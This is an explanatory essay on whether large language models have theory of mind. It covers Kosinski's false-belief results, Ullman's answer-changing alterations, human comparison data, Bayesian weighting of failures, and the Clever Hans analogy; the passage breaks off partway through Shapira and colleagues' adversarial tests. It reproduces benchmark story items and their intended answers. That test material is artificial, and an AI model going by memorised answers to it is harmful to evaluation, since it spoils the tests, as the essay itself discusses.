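# Robustness to Trivial Alterations as a Criterion for Theory of Mind

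## Theory of mind, false-belief stories and their altered versions

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, and use them to predict or explain behaviour. For example, someone might see a neighbour patting her pockets at the front door and conclude that she wants to get in and thinks she has lost her keys. Psychologists have long tested children for this ability with short stories about a character who has a false belief. Researchers have recently given similar stories to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Some models answered questions about the standard stories correctly but failed when a researcher changed a few words.

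### Belief and intention

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because mental states cannot be observed directly and because inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do. They thought purpose or intention was the state people most commonly attribute to one another, and that knowledge, belief, guessing and pretending were nearly as common.

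Premack and Woodruff's first experiment was about purpose. They showed a chimpanzee, Sarah, four videotapes of a man trying to get bananas that were out of reach, for example hanging from the ceiling or lying outside his cage. After each tape, Sarah chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem in which the man had to take cement blocks off a box that stood in his way. Premack and Woodruff preferred the explanation that Sarah took the man to want the bananas and to know how to get them. They allowed that an animal might attribute a desire without attributing knowledge, and described that as a theory of mind restricted to purpose. The test did not depend on anyone having a false belief.

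A belief represents the world as being a certain way and can be true or false, whereas an intention aims to bring something about and can succeed or fail. Predicting what a person will do usually requires knowing both. For example, to predict which cupboard a hungry man will open, one needs to know that he intends to eat and where he thinks the food is.

Most theory-of-mind tests for language models concern belief, as *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) observed of the benchmarks then in use. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) treats theory of mind as a connected set of notions rather than a single ability, and also tests models on hints, irony and social blunders. But the false-belief story has had a special standing, which *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in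 large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) traces to two inferences. Researchers took passing the test to show that a subject can attribute false beliefs, and took that in turn to show that the subject has a theory of mind.

### The two standard stories

False beliefs are useful in experiments because they separate what a character thinks from what is true. If Anna correctly believes that the milk is in the fridge, a child can predict where Anna will go just by knowing where the milk is. The prediction requires some grasp of Anna's point of view only when she is wrong.

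Two versions of the test dominate the literature. In the unexpected contents task, which Perner, Leekam and Wimmer published in 1987, a child learns that a familiar container holds something unusual, such as a crayon box full of sweets. The child must then say what someone who has not looked inside will think it contains. The example used throughout the debate about language models is a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A woman named Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before. She cannot see inside it, but she reads the label. The correct answer is that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate.

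The unexpected transfer task, often called the Sally–Anne test, is slightly older; Wimmer and Perner introduced it in 1983. In this task, the character's belief is true at first but becomes false. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. John comes back, unaware that the cat has been moved. He will think it is still in the basket and look for it there.

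### Kosinski's result

In February 2023, Kosinski (2023) reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that a language model could solve false-belief stories about as well as a nine-year-old. He used forty stories, twenty of each type. Because the published tests might have been in the models' training data, he had research assistants who did not know his hypothesis write new ones.

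Kosinski gave the model the story and the start of a sentence to complete, then recorded the probability it assigned to each possible next word. For the popcorn bag he used three openings. The first had Sam open the bag and see what it was full of, to check the facts of the story. The second tested for her belief directly: "She believes that the bag is full of". Kosinski worried that mentioning a belief might hint that it was false, so he made the third indirect: "She is delighted that she has found this bag. She loves eating".

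GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in November 2022, gave "popcorn" a probability of 100% as the continuation of the factual sentence. It gave "chocolate" 99% for the belief sentence and 82% for the indirect one. In the cat story, it gave "box" 100% for where the cat is, and "basket" 98% both for where John thinks the cat is and for where he will look.

Each story had a reversed form (chocolate in a bag with a popcorn label, for instance), and a model got credit only if it answered all six questions about the pair correctly. GPT-3.5 solved 17 of the 20 contents tasks and all 20 transfer tasks, or 93% overall. Earlier models did far worse. To check that GPT-3.5 was not responding only to word frequency, Kosinski randomly shuffled the words of each of the two example stories 10,000 times. The model then gave the right pattern of answers in 3% of cases for the bag and 11% for the cat, while guessing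 between the two words would have given 12.5%. A March 2023 version of the preprint reported 90% for GPT-3.5, a score Kosinski now compared with that of seven-year-olds, and 95% for the newly released GPT-4.

He suggested that something like theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning language. Human language is full of descriptions of what people think and want, so keeping track of mental states would help a program continue such text well. He also considered the alternative, that the model had solved the tasks by using regularities in language, without any theory of mind. He argued that this explanation has troubling implications, since nobody, including the psychologists who designed the tests, had noticed such regularities. If a machine can use them to pass, perhaps people can too.

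Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, restated this as a dilemma. Either the standard tests are valid, so language models that pass them have a theory of mind, or the models lack one, so psychologists must re-examine and possibly scrap the tests.

### Ullman's eight alterations

Ullman's reply went first to the premise that the models pass. He took the two stories that Kosinski had discussed in detail and altered each in four ways, using the same model and the same set-up. The changes relied on things that young children already understand, for instance that people can see into a transparent container and tend to believe a friend they trust. They were meant to be trivial alterations: changes of a few words that a competent reasoner should handle without difficulty. They were also answer-changing alterations, since in each case the answer that was right for the original story became wrong. (Renaming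 Sam would be an answer-preserving alteration.)

In the transparent version of the bag story, Sam still reads the label, but the bag is made of clear plastic and she can see the popcorn. In another version the bag is opaque and Sam looks at the label but cannot read. She doesn't learn about the popcorn either, so the right answer is less definite, and Ullman required only that the model not say she believes the bag contains chocolate. In the trusted-friend version, a friend tells Sam beforehand that the bag contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label, and the story states that Sam believes her. Saying that Sam expects chocolate is an even stranger mistake in the last version, where she fills the bag with popcorn herself, writes the "chocolate" label, sticks it on and then reads it.

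The alterations to the cat story are similar. In one, Ullman replaced the basket and the box with a glass chest and a transparent plastic box, so that John can see the cat when he walks in. In another, he used ordinary containers but put the cat on them instead of in them, and had John look around the room. In a third, Mark telephones John to say that he is going to move the cat to the box, and John believes him. The last keeps the original events, except that both men return together, and the question is now about Mark, who moved the cat himself. The original's closing sentence, that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away, now applies to both men.

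GPT-3.5 gave the following probabilities. For the cat, the indirect question is where the character will look.

| Story | Belief question | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|
| Bag, original | chocolate 99%, popcorn 0% | chocolate 82%, popcorn 14% |
| Transparent bag | chocolate 95%, popcorn 0% | chocolate 36%, popcorn 58% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate 98%, popcorn 0% | chocolate 78%, popcorn 15% |
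| Trusted friend | chocolate 97%, popcorn 2% | chocolate 81%, popcorn 13% |
| Sam wrote the label | chocolate 87%, popcorn 10% | chocolate 63%, popcorn 35% |
| Cat, original | basket 98%, box 0% | basket 98%, box 0% |
| Transparent containers | chest 94%, box 0% | chest 90%, box 2% |
| Cat on the containers | basket 97%, box 0% | basket 74%, box 25% |
| Mark telephones John | basket 97%, box 0% | basket 94%, box 3% |
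| Question about Mark | basket 99%, box 1% | basket 54%, box 43% |

On the belief question, the model gave the old answer every time, with a probability of at least 87%. Some of the errors persisted when the story included further help. With the transparent containers, the model still predicted that John would go to the chest, even when the story said that he looked carefully around the room. It also failed when the containers were opaque but the cat's tail stuck out of the box.

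On the indirect question, the model favoured the old answer less strongly in most of the altered stories, and for the transparent bag it no longer made the error, preferring "popcorn" to "chocolate" by 58% to 36%. So for the same story, the model answered "chocolate" when asked what Sam believes is in the bag and "popcorn" when asked what Sam is looking forward to. An earlier version of Ullman's paper had reported an error on both questions. He corrected it after tracing the difference to a stray double space before "Sam finds the bag", which had put "chocolate" ahead at 53%.

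Ullman concluded that theory of mind had probably not emerged in these models. He expected that later models might well pass his altered tests. Even if they did, he thought one could doubt that they had a theory of mind while still trusting the tests for people.

### The 2024 version

Kosinski published the study in 2024 as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, with a much harder test. Each of the forty tasks now included, alongside the false-belief story, three true-belief controls, which are near-copies in which the character has no reason to be mistaken. In the controls for the cat story, John is in the room when Mark moves the cat, or Mark tells him about it afterwards, or Mark takes the cat out, plays with it and puts it back in the basket. Each task also included reversed versions of all four stories, for a total of eight scenarios and sixteen questions. A model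 had to answer all sixteen correctly to pass the task, so one that always treated the character as mistaken would now score zero.

GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the level of six-year-old children. It did better on unexpected contents (90%) than on unexpected transfer (60%). The version of GPT-3.5 that had done so well in 2023 fell from 90% to 20%. Its score dropped to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories at the reviewers' request, and to 20% when he added the true-belief controls. The same two changes lowered GPT-4's score from 95% to 75%. This time he left it to the reader to decide whether current models had a theory of mind.

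Accounts of the field such as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still present Kosinski's stories and Ullman's alterations together. Strachan and colleagues later reproduced the failures in GPT models, though the people they tested also failed on half of the alterations, and Hu and colleagues call the evidence on language models mixed. The question is whether such a failure shows that a system lacks theory of mind. If it does, one error about a transparent bag can outweigh many correct answers. But the error may instead come from something else the story demands, in which case a system that makes it could still have a theory of mind.

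## What the robustness criterion says and how strong it is

The robustness criterion is the claim that we should attribute theory of mind to a system only if its answers stay correct when a test is trivially altered. Writers on language models often appeal to it. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) grants that leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but adds that their performance is brittle under simple changes. How much that brittleness matters depends on whether robustness is treated as necessary for theory of mind, sufficient for it, or only evidence about it.

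### Necessary, sufficient or evidence

If robustness is necessary for theory of mind, any system that has theory of mind will handle the alterations, and one clear failure is enough to show that a system lacks it. Ullman relied on something like this requirement when he described his changes as ones that "shouldn't matter to an entity that has ToM".

If robustness is sufficient, a system that handles the alterations has theory of mind, whatever goes on inside it. Ullman rejected this because he thought one could still doubt that a model that passed had theory of mind. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) come closer to accepting it in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, where they treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it, at least for the purposes of their study.

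The evidential reading is weaker than either. On this reading, a failure makes it less likely that the system has theory of mind and a success makes it more likely, by amounts that depend on the test. Some of Ullman's wording fits this reading better than the strict one. He argued that outlying failures should outweigh average success rates, which is a claim about how much each should count as evidence.

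Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) turn the criterion into a pass mark in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*. They credit a model with "robust" theory of mind if it scores above 50% on every one of ten kinds of alteration, and with a "limited" form if it does so on at least five. None of the six older open models they tested reached the higher mark, and two (Llama 3 70B and DBRX) reached the lower one. The higher mark is lenient in one way, because a model could reach it while getting nearly half the questions of every kind wrong. But a model that was perfect on nine kinds would still miss it by scoring 50% or lower on the tenth. Nickel and colleagues did not test people on their stories, so we don't know whether people would qualify.

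### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

A system that changes its answer after an answer-preserving alteration, such as a change of names, has responded to something irrelevant, while one that keeps its old answer after an answer-changing alteration has missed something relevant.

All of Ullman's alterations changed the correct answer, and in nearly every case GPT-3.5 went wrong by repeating its answer to the original story. In the trusted-friend version, the friend's warning is highly relevant and the model hardly reacted to it, so Ullman had the fault backwards when he wrote that the model's reasoning "is sensitive to small irrelevant perturbations". The only irrelevant change that clearly affected his results was the stray double space.

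Nickel and colleagues tested both kinds. When their six models answered directly, they averaged 67.2% on unaltered stories and 66.7% on stories with unrelated details added. The average fell to 38.9% when the container became transparent and to 32.9% when the object was on the container instead of in it. The contrast was sharpest for Llama 3 70B, which answered every question correctly on the unaltered stories and on those with unrelated details, but scored 43% when the container was transparent and 20% when the object was on it. Judging from the percentages, each model answered only about eight to fourteen questions for each kind of alteration, so the exact values mean little. Still, guessing between two answers would give 50% on average, so a score of 20% suggests that the model was following a rule that worked on the original story but gave the wrong answer on the altered one.

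Asking the models to reason step by step didn't remove the difference. Their average rose to 89.6% on the unaltered stories and 78.6% on those with unrelated details. With transparent containers it rose only to 43.5%, and with "on" it fell to 24.2%.

A shortcut is a cue or rule that gives the right answer on familiar items without representing any mental state. A system that relies on one can pass any number of alterations that preserve the answer. If its rule is to name the place where the character left the object, new names and new objects make no difference. The near-perfect scores that Strachan and colleagues obtained from models on new stories with the same logic as the old ones are therefore limited evidence that the models represent mental states. An anonymous reviewer of their paper similarly said that changing "Sally" to "Wally" would not count as a real variation.

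Answer-changing alterations are also insufficient on their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes Ullman's changes as removing the character's false belief. A program that ignored the character and always named the object's true location would get all four of his altered cat stories right and fail only on the original. A fair test of robustness therefore has to include the original story and both kinds of alteration.

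### The multiplication argument

Ullman defended the weight he gave to a few failures with an analogy. Suppose that a machine correctly answers 100 problems such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, and then fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be a mistake to average the results and announce that the machine is over 99% successful at multiplication. The failure suggests that it had memorised the easy products and never learned to multiply. Applied to theory of mind, the argument runs as follows:

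1. To have theory of mind is to have a general procedure for working out mental states, just as to know multiplication is to have a general procedure for finding products.
2. A system with the general procedure gets simple variants of a problem right.
3. A system without it can still get the standard problems right, for example from memory.
4. GPT-3.5 got the standard stories right and simple variants of them wrong.
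5. So GPT-3.5 lacks theory of mind, and its successes on the standard stories do not show otherwise.

The premise about memory is the easiest to accept. The reviewer of Strachan and colleagues' paper imagined a machine whose training text contains 10,000 copies of "241 × 3,728 = 898,448". A correct answer from that machine shows very little, whereas the same answer from a child who has never seen the problem is good evidence that the child can multiply. How much a correct answer shows depends on what the test-taker has seen before, so the same story can be a fair test of a four-year-old and a poor test of a language model. But someone who answers from memory may also know the procedure. Hu and colleagues note that people may sometimes use lookup tables to multiply. Most adults remember 5 × 5 and can still work out 213 × 261 on paper.

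The claim that a system with the procedure gets simple variants right is less secure, even in arithmetic. Multiplying 213 by 261 takes nine single-digit products, plus carrying and adding, and people who know the method sometimes slip. But the kind of error helps show whether there was a procedure. The correct product is 55,593, so an answer of 55,493 would point to a slip in a sound procedure, while an answer of 21 would suggest no procedure at all. GPT-3.5's errors look more like the 21, because it confidently gave the answer to a different story. This would help Ullman's case a good deal if people made a different kind of error on his stories.

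It also counts in his favour that most of the altered stories seem easier than the originals, whereas 213 × 261 is obviously harder than 5 × 5. The reader of an altered story usually no longer has to keep the character's belief apart from the facts. One can reply that the altered stories have greater auxiliary demands, which are the things a task requires besides the capacity it is meant to measure.

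The most doubtful premise is that theory of mind is a single general procedure. Hu and colleagues list several accounts of how people attribute mental states. On one, people have a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and they use it to reason from an action back to its likely causes. That procedure is general, so it should work for transparent bags as well as opaque ones. On another, people apply their own decision-making to the other person's situation. On a third, they go directly from what they can observe to a mental state. If the third account is right, someone could be reliable in familiar kinds of situation and poor in others, and uneven performance would be normal for a creature that does attribute mental states.

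Even a general procedure needs correct information. Multiplication needs only two numbers, but working out what Sam believes requires knowing what she can see, whether she can read and whether her friend is honest. A system might therefore soundly infer Sam's beliefs from what it thinks she has seen, but still answer wrongly because it misjudged what she saw. Ullman allowed for this in the case of the cat on the box, writing that the error might reflect a failure of theory of mind, scene understanding, relational reasoning or something else.

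Strachan and colleagues made the same point during peer review, saying that their altered stories tested physical and spatial knowledge as well as the tracking of mental states. The reviewer replied that the original stories do too. Sally fails to see the object being moved because she is out of the room, and understanding that takes some grasp of lines of sight. This is a good reply if the models reason their way through the original stories, since that would show they can handle such facts. If they use a shortcut, their success on the originals is not evidence of physical knowledge, and a gap in that knowledge could still explain their failures on the altered stories.

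The argument shows only that GPT-3.5 did not reliably take into account what a character could see or had been told. Its conclusion, that GPT-3.5 had no theory of mind, follows only if having one requires doing this reliably.

### How much one failure weighs

Bayes' rule makes the evidential reading precise. Let M be the hypothesis that a system reasons about mental states, S the hypothesis that it uses a shortcut, and E a test result. In its odds form, the rule is:

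P(M given E) / P(S given E) = [P(M) / P(S)] × [P(E given M) / P(E given S)]

The first bracket on the right is the prior odds, which express how plausible M was compared with S before the test. The second is the likelihood ratio, which expresses how much better M predicts the result than S does. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The prior odds are even, and a system using the shortcut fails an altered story 90% of the time. The table shows how the effect of a single result depends on how often competent minds fail the story.

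| Result | Probability under M | Probability under S | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a standard story | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 50% |
| Fails an altered story that competent minds rarely fail | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 5% |
| Fails an altered story that competent minds fail half the time | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 36% |
| Passes an altered story that competent minds rarely fail | 0.95 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 90% |
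| Passes an altered story that competent minds fail half the time | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 83% |

If a mindreader and a shortcut are equally likely to pass a standard story, the likelihood ratio is 1, and forty successes leave the odds unchanged, just as one does. The multiplication argument is therefore right that a single failure on a well-chosen altered story can outweigh any number of successes on stories that a shortcut would also pass. But this requires the ratio to be exactly 1. If a mindreader passed 99% of standard stories and the shortcut only 95%, forty independent successes would multiply the odds in favour of M by about five.

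How strongly a failure on an altered story counts against M depends heavily on how often competent minds fail that story. If they rarely fail, one failure lowers the probability of M from 50% to 5%. If they fail half the time, one failure lowers it only to 36%. A success on the altered story is strong evidence for M in both cases. The rule that failures outweigh successes therefore holds only for successes on standard stories.

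Ullman also recommended starting with a strong presumption that models lack theory of mind, because people are prone to see minds where there are none. This presumption lowers the prior odds but does not change the likelihood ratio. With prior odds of 1 to 9 (a probability of 10%), failing a story that competent minds fail half the time lowers the probability of M only to about 6%, so most of a sceptic's confidence after the test comes from the prior.

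The likelihood ratios of several results can be multiplied only if the results are independent under each hypothesis. Ten independent failures with a ratio of 1/18 each (0.05 divided by 0.9) would reduce the odds by a factor of more than three trillion. But if all ten stories involve transparent containers, the failures probably have a common cause, and the last nine add little evidence to the first.

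Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, gave GPT-4 fourteen stories about mislabelled transparent containers, twenty times each. It answered about 20% correctly. Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference, but adding that the character looks at the container and recognises what is inside raised the score to about 90%. The same missing inference seems to cause most of the errors, so failures across the fourteen stories are closer to one piece of evidence than to fourteen. Repeating a story shows how consistently a model makes an error but doesn't reveal new kinds of error. Failures on unrelated alterations, such as a glass chest and a telephone call, would be stronger evidence.

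### How people did on the altered stories

Strachan and colleagues supplied the human comparison that Ullman's study lacked. They applied his four alterations of the cat story to three stories: the original about John's cat, one about Lucy's orange juice and one about the chocolate biscuits at Grace's grandmother's house. Each of the 757 participants read one story. Of these, 152 read an unaltered story, and 150 to 152 read each kind of alteration. The models answered each story fifteen times in separate chats.

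People failed two of the four kinds of alteration. When the containers were transparent, or the object was on them instead of in them, people were likely to say that the character would look where he or she had left the object. They did well when another character had announced the move in advance, and when the question was about the character who had moved the object. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed the same two kinds, and also the one with the announcement.

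De Haan and colleagues later wrote new stories following Ullman's principles to test four models that reason before answering: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. They scored each answer and its reasoning between 0 and 1. The table shows their results for the cat-type stories beside the earlier results.

| Alteration | People | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Four reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
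| Transparent containers | Failed | Failed | 0 (GPT-5: 0.5) |
| Object on the container | Failed | Failed | 0 |
| Move announced in advance | Passed | Failed | 1 |
| Question about the mover | Passed | Not listed among the failures | Not tested |

Competent minds often fail the stories with transparent containers and "on", so by the reasoning of the Bayesian example, a model's failure on them is weak evidence against theory of mind. People handle the announced move well, so GPT-4's failure there is the most damaging result in the set, although the debate has paid much more attention to transparency. The reasoning models no longer make that error. On these stories they went wrong only where people also do, though de Haan and colleagues used very few items of each kind, and a model's score of 0 may still be worse than people's.

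The human results don't cover the transparent bag, because Strachan and colleagues altered only stories in which an object moves, not stories about a mislabelled container. Pi and colleagues nonetheless cite the study as showing that people also struggle with the transparent version of the contents task. The same four reasoning models mostly got de Haan and colleagues' versions of the bag story right, including the transparent one.

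The reviewer was unimpressed by the human errors. Models seemed much worse than people, and pointing out that people also get multiplication problems wrong would be a poor defence of a machine that was claimed to multiply. The reviewer wanted to know whether people went wrong in the same way as the machines. The supplement gives a partial answer. On the two kinds that both failed, people gave the same wrong answer as the models, naming the old location. This somewhat weakens the comparison with a machine that answers 21, because people, who have theory of mind if anyone does, also give an answer that looks like a memorised response to the original story. They may reach it in a different way, though.

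### Whether the altered stories have one right answer

People may have failed these two kinds of story because the stories are unclear. For example, the version with transparent containers keeps the original statement that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away. The question is, "When John comes back home, where will he look for the cat?"

The intended answer is the box, because John can see the cat in it. But the question can also be read as being about the moment he arrives, before he has seen anything, when he would still expect the cat to be in the chest. The phrase "look for" supports this second reading, since people don't usually look for something in plain view. The remark that John doesn't know what happened also makes it easier to think he is still mistaken, although he can see where the cat is without knowing how it got there.

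The other two stories also have problems. Grace always takes her biscuit from the same container when she visits, so habit might lead her there even if the biscuits are visible elsewhere. Lucy's juice ends up on top of the fridge, which may not be the first place she sees. In the "on" versions, the character does at least look around the room, and people failed those as well.

Strachan and colleagues noticed that in the two kinds that people failed, the character can learn the truth only after returning, whereas in the two they passed, the character's belief is already settled by then. This fits the diagnosis, because uncertainty about which moment the question refers to would cause errors only in the kinds that people failed. The remark about not knowing what happened can't be the whole explanation, because it also appears in the stories that people passed. De Haan and colleagues suggest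 that the models failed because the changes are trivial only to someone who can picture the scene. That does not explain why people, who can picture scenes, fail on the same two kinds.

The transparent bag is a better item. Sam reads the label with the bag in front of her, and the question is what she believes it contains, so there is no earlier moment to confuse with the present one. The wording might still mislead slightly, because the story ends with Sam reading the label and, as Hu and colleagues point out, readers expect a writer to mention things for a reason. The trusted-friend version is also fairly clear. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), which proposes a formal account of how people infer beliefs, gives "popcorn" as the right answer because Sam has more reason to trust her friend than the label.

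### What counts as trivial

If people have theory of mind and fail two of Ullman's four alterations of the cat story, then either robustness is not strictly necessary for theory of mind or those two alterations are not trivial. Strachan and colleagues drew the second conclusion and warned against confusing what people "ought to" find trivial with what is actually trivial.

If an alteration is trivial whenever the right answer follows from facts that every child knows, such as that people can see through glass, then the strict criterion is false, because people sometimes fail such alterations. If an alteration is trivial only when people nearly always get it right, the criterion avoids this problem, but nobody can call an alteration trivial before trying it on people. The reviewer's own example shows that intuition is an unreliable guide to which alterations are trivial. Anna leaves her purse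 with Beth, who thinks about taking out the concert tickets but moves them to another pocket only once Anna is back. GPT-4 answered that Anna would look in the old pocket. The reviewer offered this as evidence against the model, but also guessed that developmental psychologists skimming the story would make the same mistake.

A comparative version of the criterion avoids the problem by requiring a system to do about as well as people on the same altered stories. GPT-4 did not meet it in 2024, because it failed the stories with an announced move. Human performance is a reasonable standard if the question is whether a system has the ability that people have. But a different kind of mind might find other things easy, so falling short of people on a particular item would be weaker evidence that it has no theory of mind at all.

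### Training away

Ullman declined to publish a systematic generator of altered stories. He feared that developers would train models on its output, and that the models would learn "a smooth tiling of the space of possible examples" without learning to reason about minds. In a footnote, he apologised to future researchers because his own paper was likely to have the same effect.

Hu and colleagues call it "training away" when a model is updated on the items it failed but its underlying method stays the same. They illustrate this with a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. Whenever it fails, it adds the problem and the correct product to the table. Its score keeps improving, but it never learns to multiply. If only a limited set of numbers came up, it would eventually stop making mistakes. Ned Block's imagined machine, which stores a reply for every conversation, is an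 extreme version of this idea.

In the Bayesian example, a system using the shortcut originally had a 10% chance of passing an altered story, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of 9.5. If training on published alterations raises that chance to 90%, the ratio drops to 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, and the altered story becomes as uninformative as a standard one. The main reason robustness on a known set of alterations is not sufficient for theory of mind is that success may show only that the training data covered those alterations.

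Researchers have two partial remedies. Hu and colleagues recommend testing openly available models, which stay fixed, because a company can update a closed model without outsiders knowing what has changed. Testing a fixed model doesn't help with later models, whose training data may include everything published in the meantime. De Haan and colleagues wrote a new story for each of Ullman's principles, in case the originals had been in the training data. New wording prevents a model from recalling the text, but it helps less if the model has trained on many other stories built on the same principles.

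Their results suggest that coverage is not the whole explanation. Ullman published the transparent containers and the cat on the box in the same paper as the mislabelled bags, with the intended answers to all of them. If the reasoning models had just learned his published answers, they should have improved on every variation. They did well on the bags and the announced move, but scored at or near zero on the other two. However, training text may contain far more about misleading labels and messages than about objects in transparent containers, and such uneven coverage could produce the same pattern.

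## Clever Hans and the explanation by shallow cues

When a language model passes a standard story and fails an altered one, the usual explanation is that it used a shortcut. People who give this explanation often mention Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught the animal arithmetic. Hans answered questions by tapping his hoof, and seemed able to read, spell, count, name the weekday of a given date and identify musical notes. Pfungst's experiments in 1904 showed that the horse could do none of these things. He described them in *Clever Hans*, which appeared in English in 1911.

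### How Pfungst found the cue

Pfungst began by varying whether anyone present knew the answer. To test whether Hans could read numbers, for example, he showed the horse cards that no one else could see and compared the results with trials in which the questioner knew the number.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
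| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the total.

Some of the exceptions also suggested that Hans relied on people who knew the answer. When Pfungst asked Hans to spell words using a table of letters, Pfungst knew the positions of only "a" and "s", the only letters Hans got right. Hans also gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, and his keeper, who was present, knew the weekdays of those four.

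So Hans depended on someone who knew the answer, but it was still unclear how he got it from them. Von Osten thought Hans could hear a question that the questioner spoke only inwardly, and reported that the horse failed when he wore ear-muffs. When Pfungst repeated the test, Hans gave some correct answers with his ears covered. He did just as well when Pfungst didn't ask the question at all, even silently. The information therefore had to reach Hans while he was tapping.

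Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. Hans wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort could not explain the difference. Pfungst separately counted another 11 trials in which he couldn't tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. This separation mattered in an earlier round with smaller blinders, where Hans was right in 24% of the trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner and in 72% of the doubtful ones. Von Osten treated doubtful trials as if Hans had seen nothing, which would have given a combined success rate of about 53% and hidden the importance of sight.

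Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten jerked his head up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Questioners made these movements without meaning to. As far as Pfungst could tell, Hans never looked at the things he was supposed to be counting or reading.

### What makes a shortcut explanation strong

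The head movements explain why Hans did equally well at music and arithmetic, why he could spell with only two letters and why he tried so hard to see past the blinders. They also explain some of his mistakes. In one series of number cards that Pfungst printed, all five wrong answers were too high (such as 14 for an 8 and 17 for a 10), as one would expect if the horse kept tapping because nobody gave the signal to stop. The explanation is incomplete, since in another test Hans gave the number 8 as 5, 6 and 4.

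Von Osten's theory about hearing also specified a cue, which is why Pfungst could refute it. Someone who said only that Hans was using a trick would have been right but could not have predicted the effect of ear-muffs or blinders.

The same standard applies to language models. The claim that a model relies on surface patterns fits any failure, and if the model later passes, a critic can say that the patterns happened to cover that case. The claim that the model names the place where the character left the object is much more informative, because it predicts which alterations will cause errors and what the wrong answer will be. GPT-3.5's answers to Ullman's belief questions fit this claim well.

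Pfungst removed the cue and kept the problem the same, whereas Ullman kept the familiar cues and changed the right answer. Either method can distinguish a shortcut from the ability it imitates. A card with an 8 on it is no harder to read when the questioner can't see it, so Hans's failures could not be due to a harder task. An altered story, however, may add auxiliary demands, so a model's failure on it is less direct evidence that the model lacks the ability.

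### Rules about behaviour

Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli raised a more general problem for research on animals in a 2007 paper, *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything remotely resembling a 'theory of mind'*. Suppose that a low-ranking chimpanzee leaves food alone if a dominant one has been facing it, but takes food that was behind a barrier. One explanation is that the chimpanzee knows what the dominant has seen. Another is that it follows a rule: avoid food that a dominant has been facing. The general argument goes like this:

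1. An animal can infer another's mental state only from things it can observe, such as posture or the direction of a gaze.
2. If it reads minds, it uses the inferred state to predict what the other will do.
3. A rule that goes straight from the same observations to the same prediction would produce the same behaviour.
4. So for any behaviour that seems to show mindreading, there is a rule about observable behaviour that would explain it equally well.

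The argument also applies to language models, where the words of the story replace what the animal observes. However many stories a model gets right, someone can write rules that link the wording to the answers without mentioning beliefs.

The standard reply is that the list of rules keeps growing. Sam might learn what is in the bag by reading the label, looking through the plastic, hearing from a friend or filling the bag herself. Her belief might affect what she says, whether she is pleased and whether she opens the bag. Linking each of the four sources directly to each of the three effects takes twelve rules. If all four sources lead to a belief and the belief leads to the three effects, seven links are enough. A fifth source would add three rules to the first account and one link to the second. The psychologist Andrew Whiten defended a version of this idea in the 1990s, describing a mental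 state as an intervening variable that connects many causes to many effects.

The larger advantage of the mindreading account is that it makes predictions, such as how Sam will act if she smells the popcorn. The list predicts nothing about smell until someone adds a rule, and a person who adds rules only after seeing the results could explain any results.

This reply has limits. Hans was following a simple rule, so mindreading can explain a pattern neatly without being the true explanation. The simplicity of an explanation also counts for less with a language model than with a chimpanzee, because a network with billions of parameters, trained on a huge amount of text, might contain a very long list of rules. And an internal state that connects many cues to many actions might represent a type of situation rather than a belief.

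Penn and Povinelli thought the question could be tested, and they favoured experiments like one that Cecilia Heyes had proposed. In it, an animal wears two kinds of goggles and learns that it can see through only one of them. The experimenter then tests how the animal expects a person wearing each kind to behave. The animal has never seen anyone else wear the goggles, so it can't have learned a rule from how wearers behave. The equivalent for a language model would be a story in which a character learns something in a way that the training text doesn't cover, but this is hard to confirm if the model's training data is secret.

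### Adversarial tests of GPT-4

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) made the comparison with Hans explicit in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*. They tested fifteen language models, the newest from March 2023, on six sets of tasks, including false-belief stories, questions about people's motives and feelings, and stories in which someone makes a tactless remark without realising it. Results varied widely. The best model scored 96% on questions about the behaviour of animated shapes. On the tactless remarks, GPT-4 answered all the questions about a story correctly only 27% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 30%.

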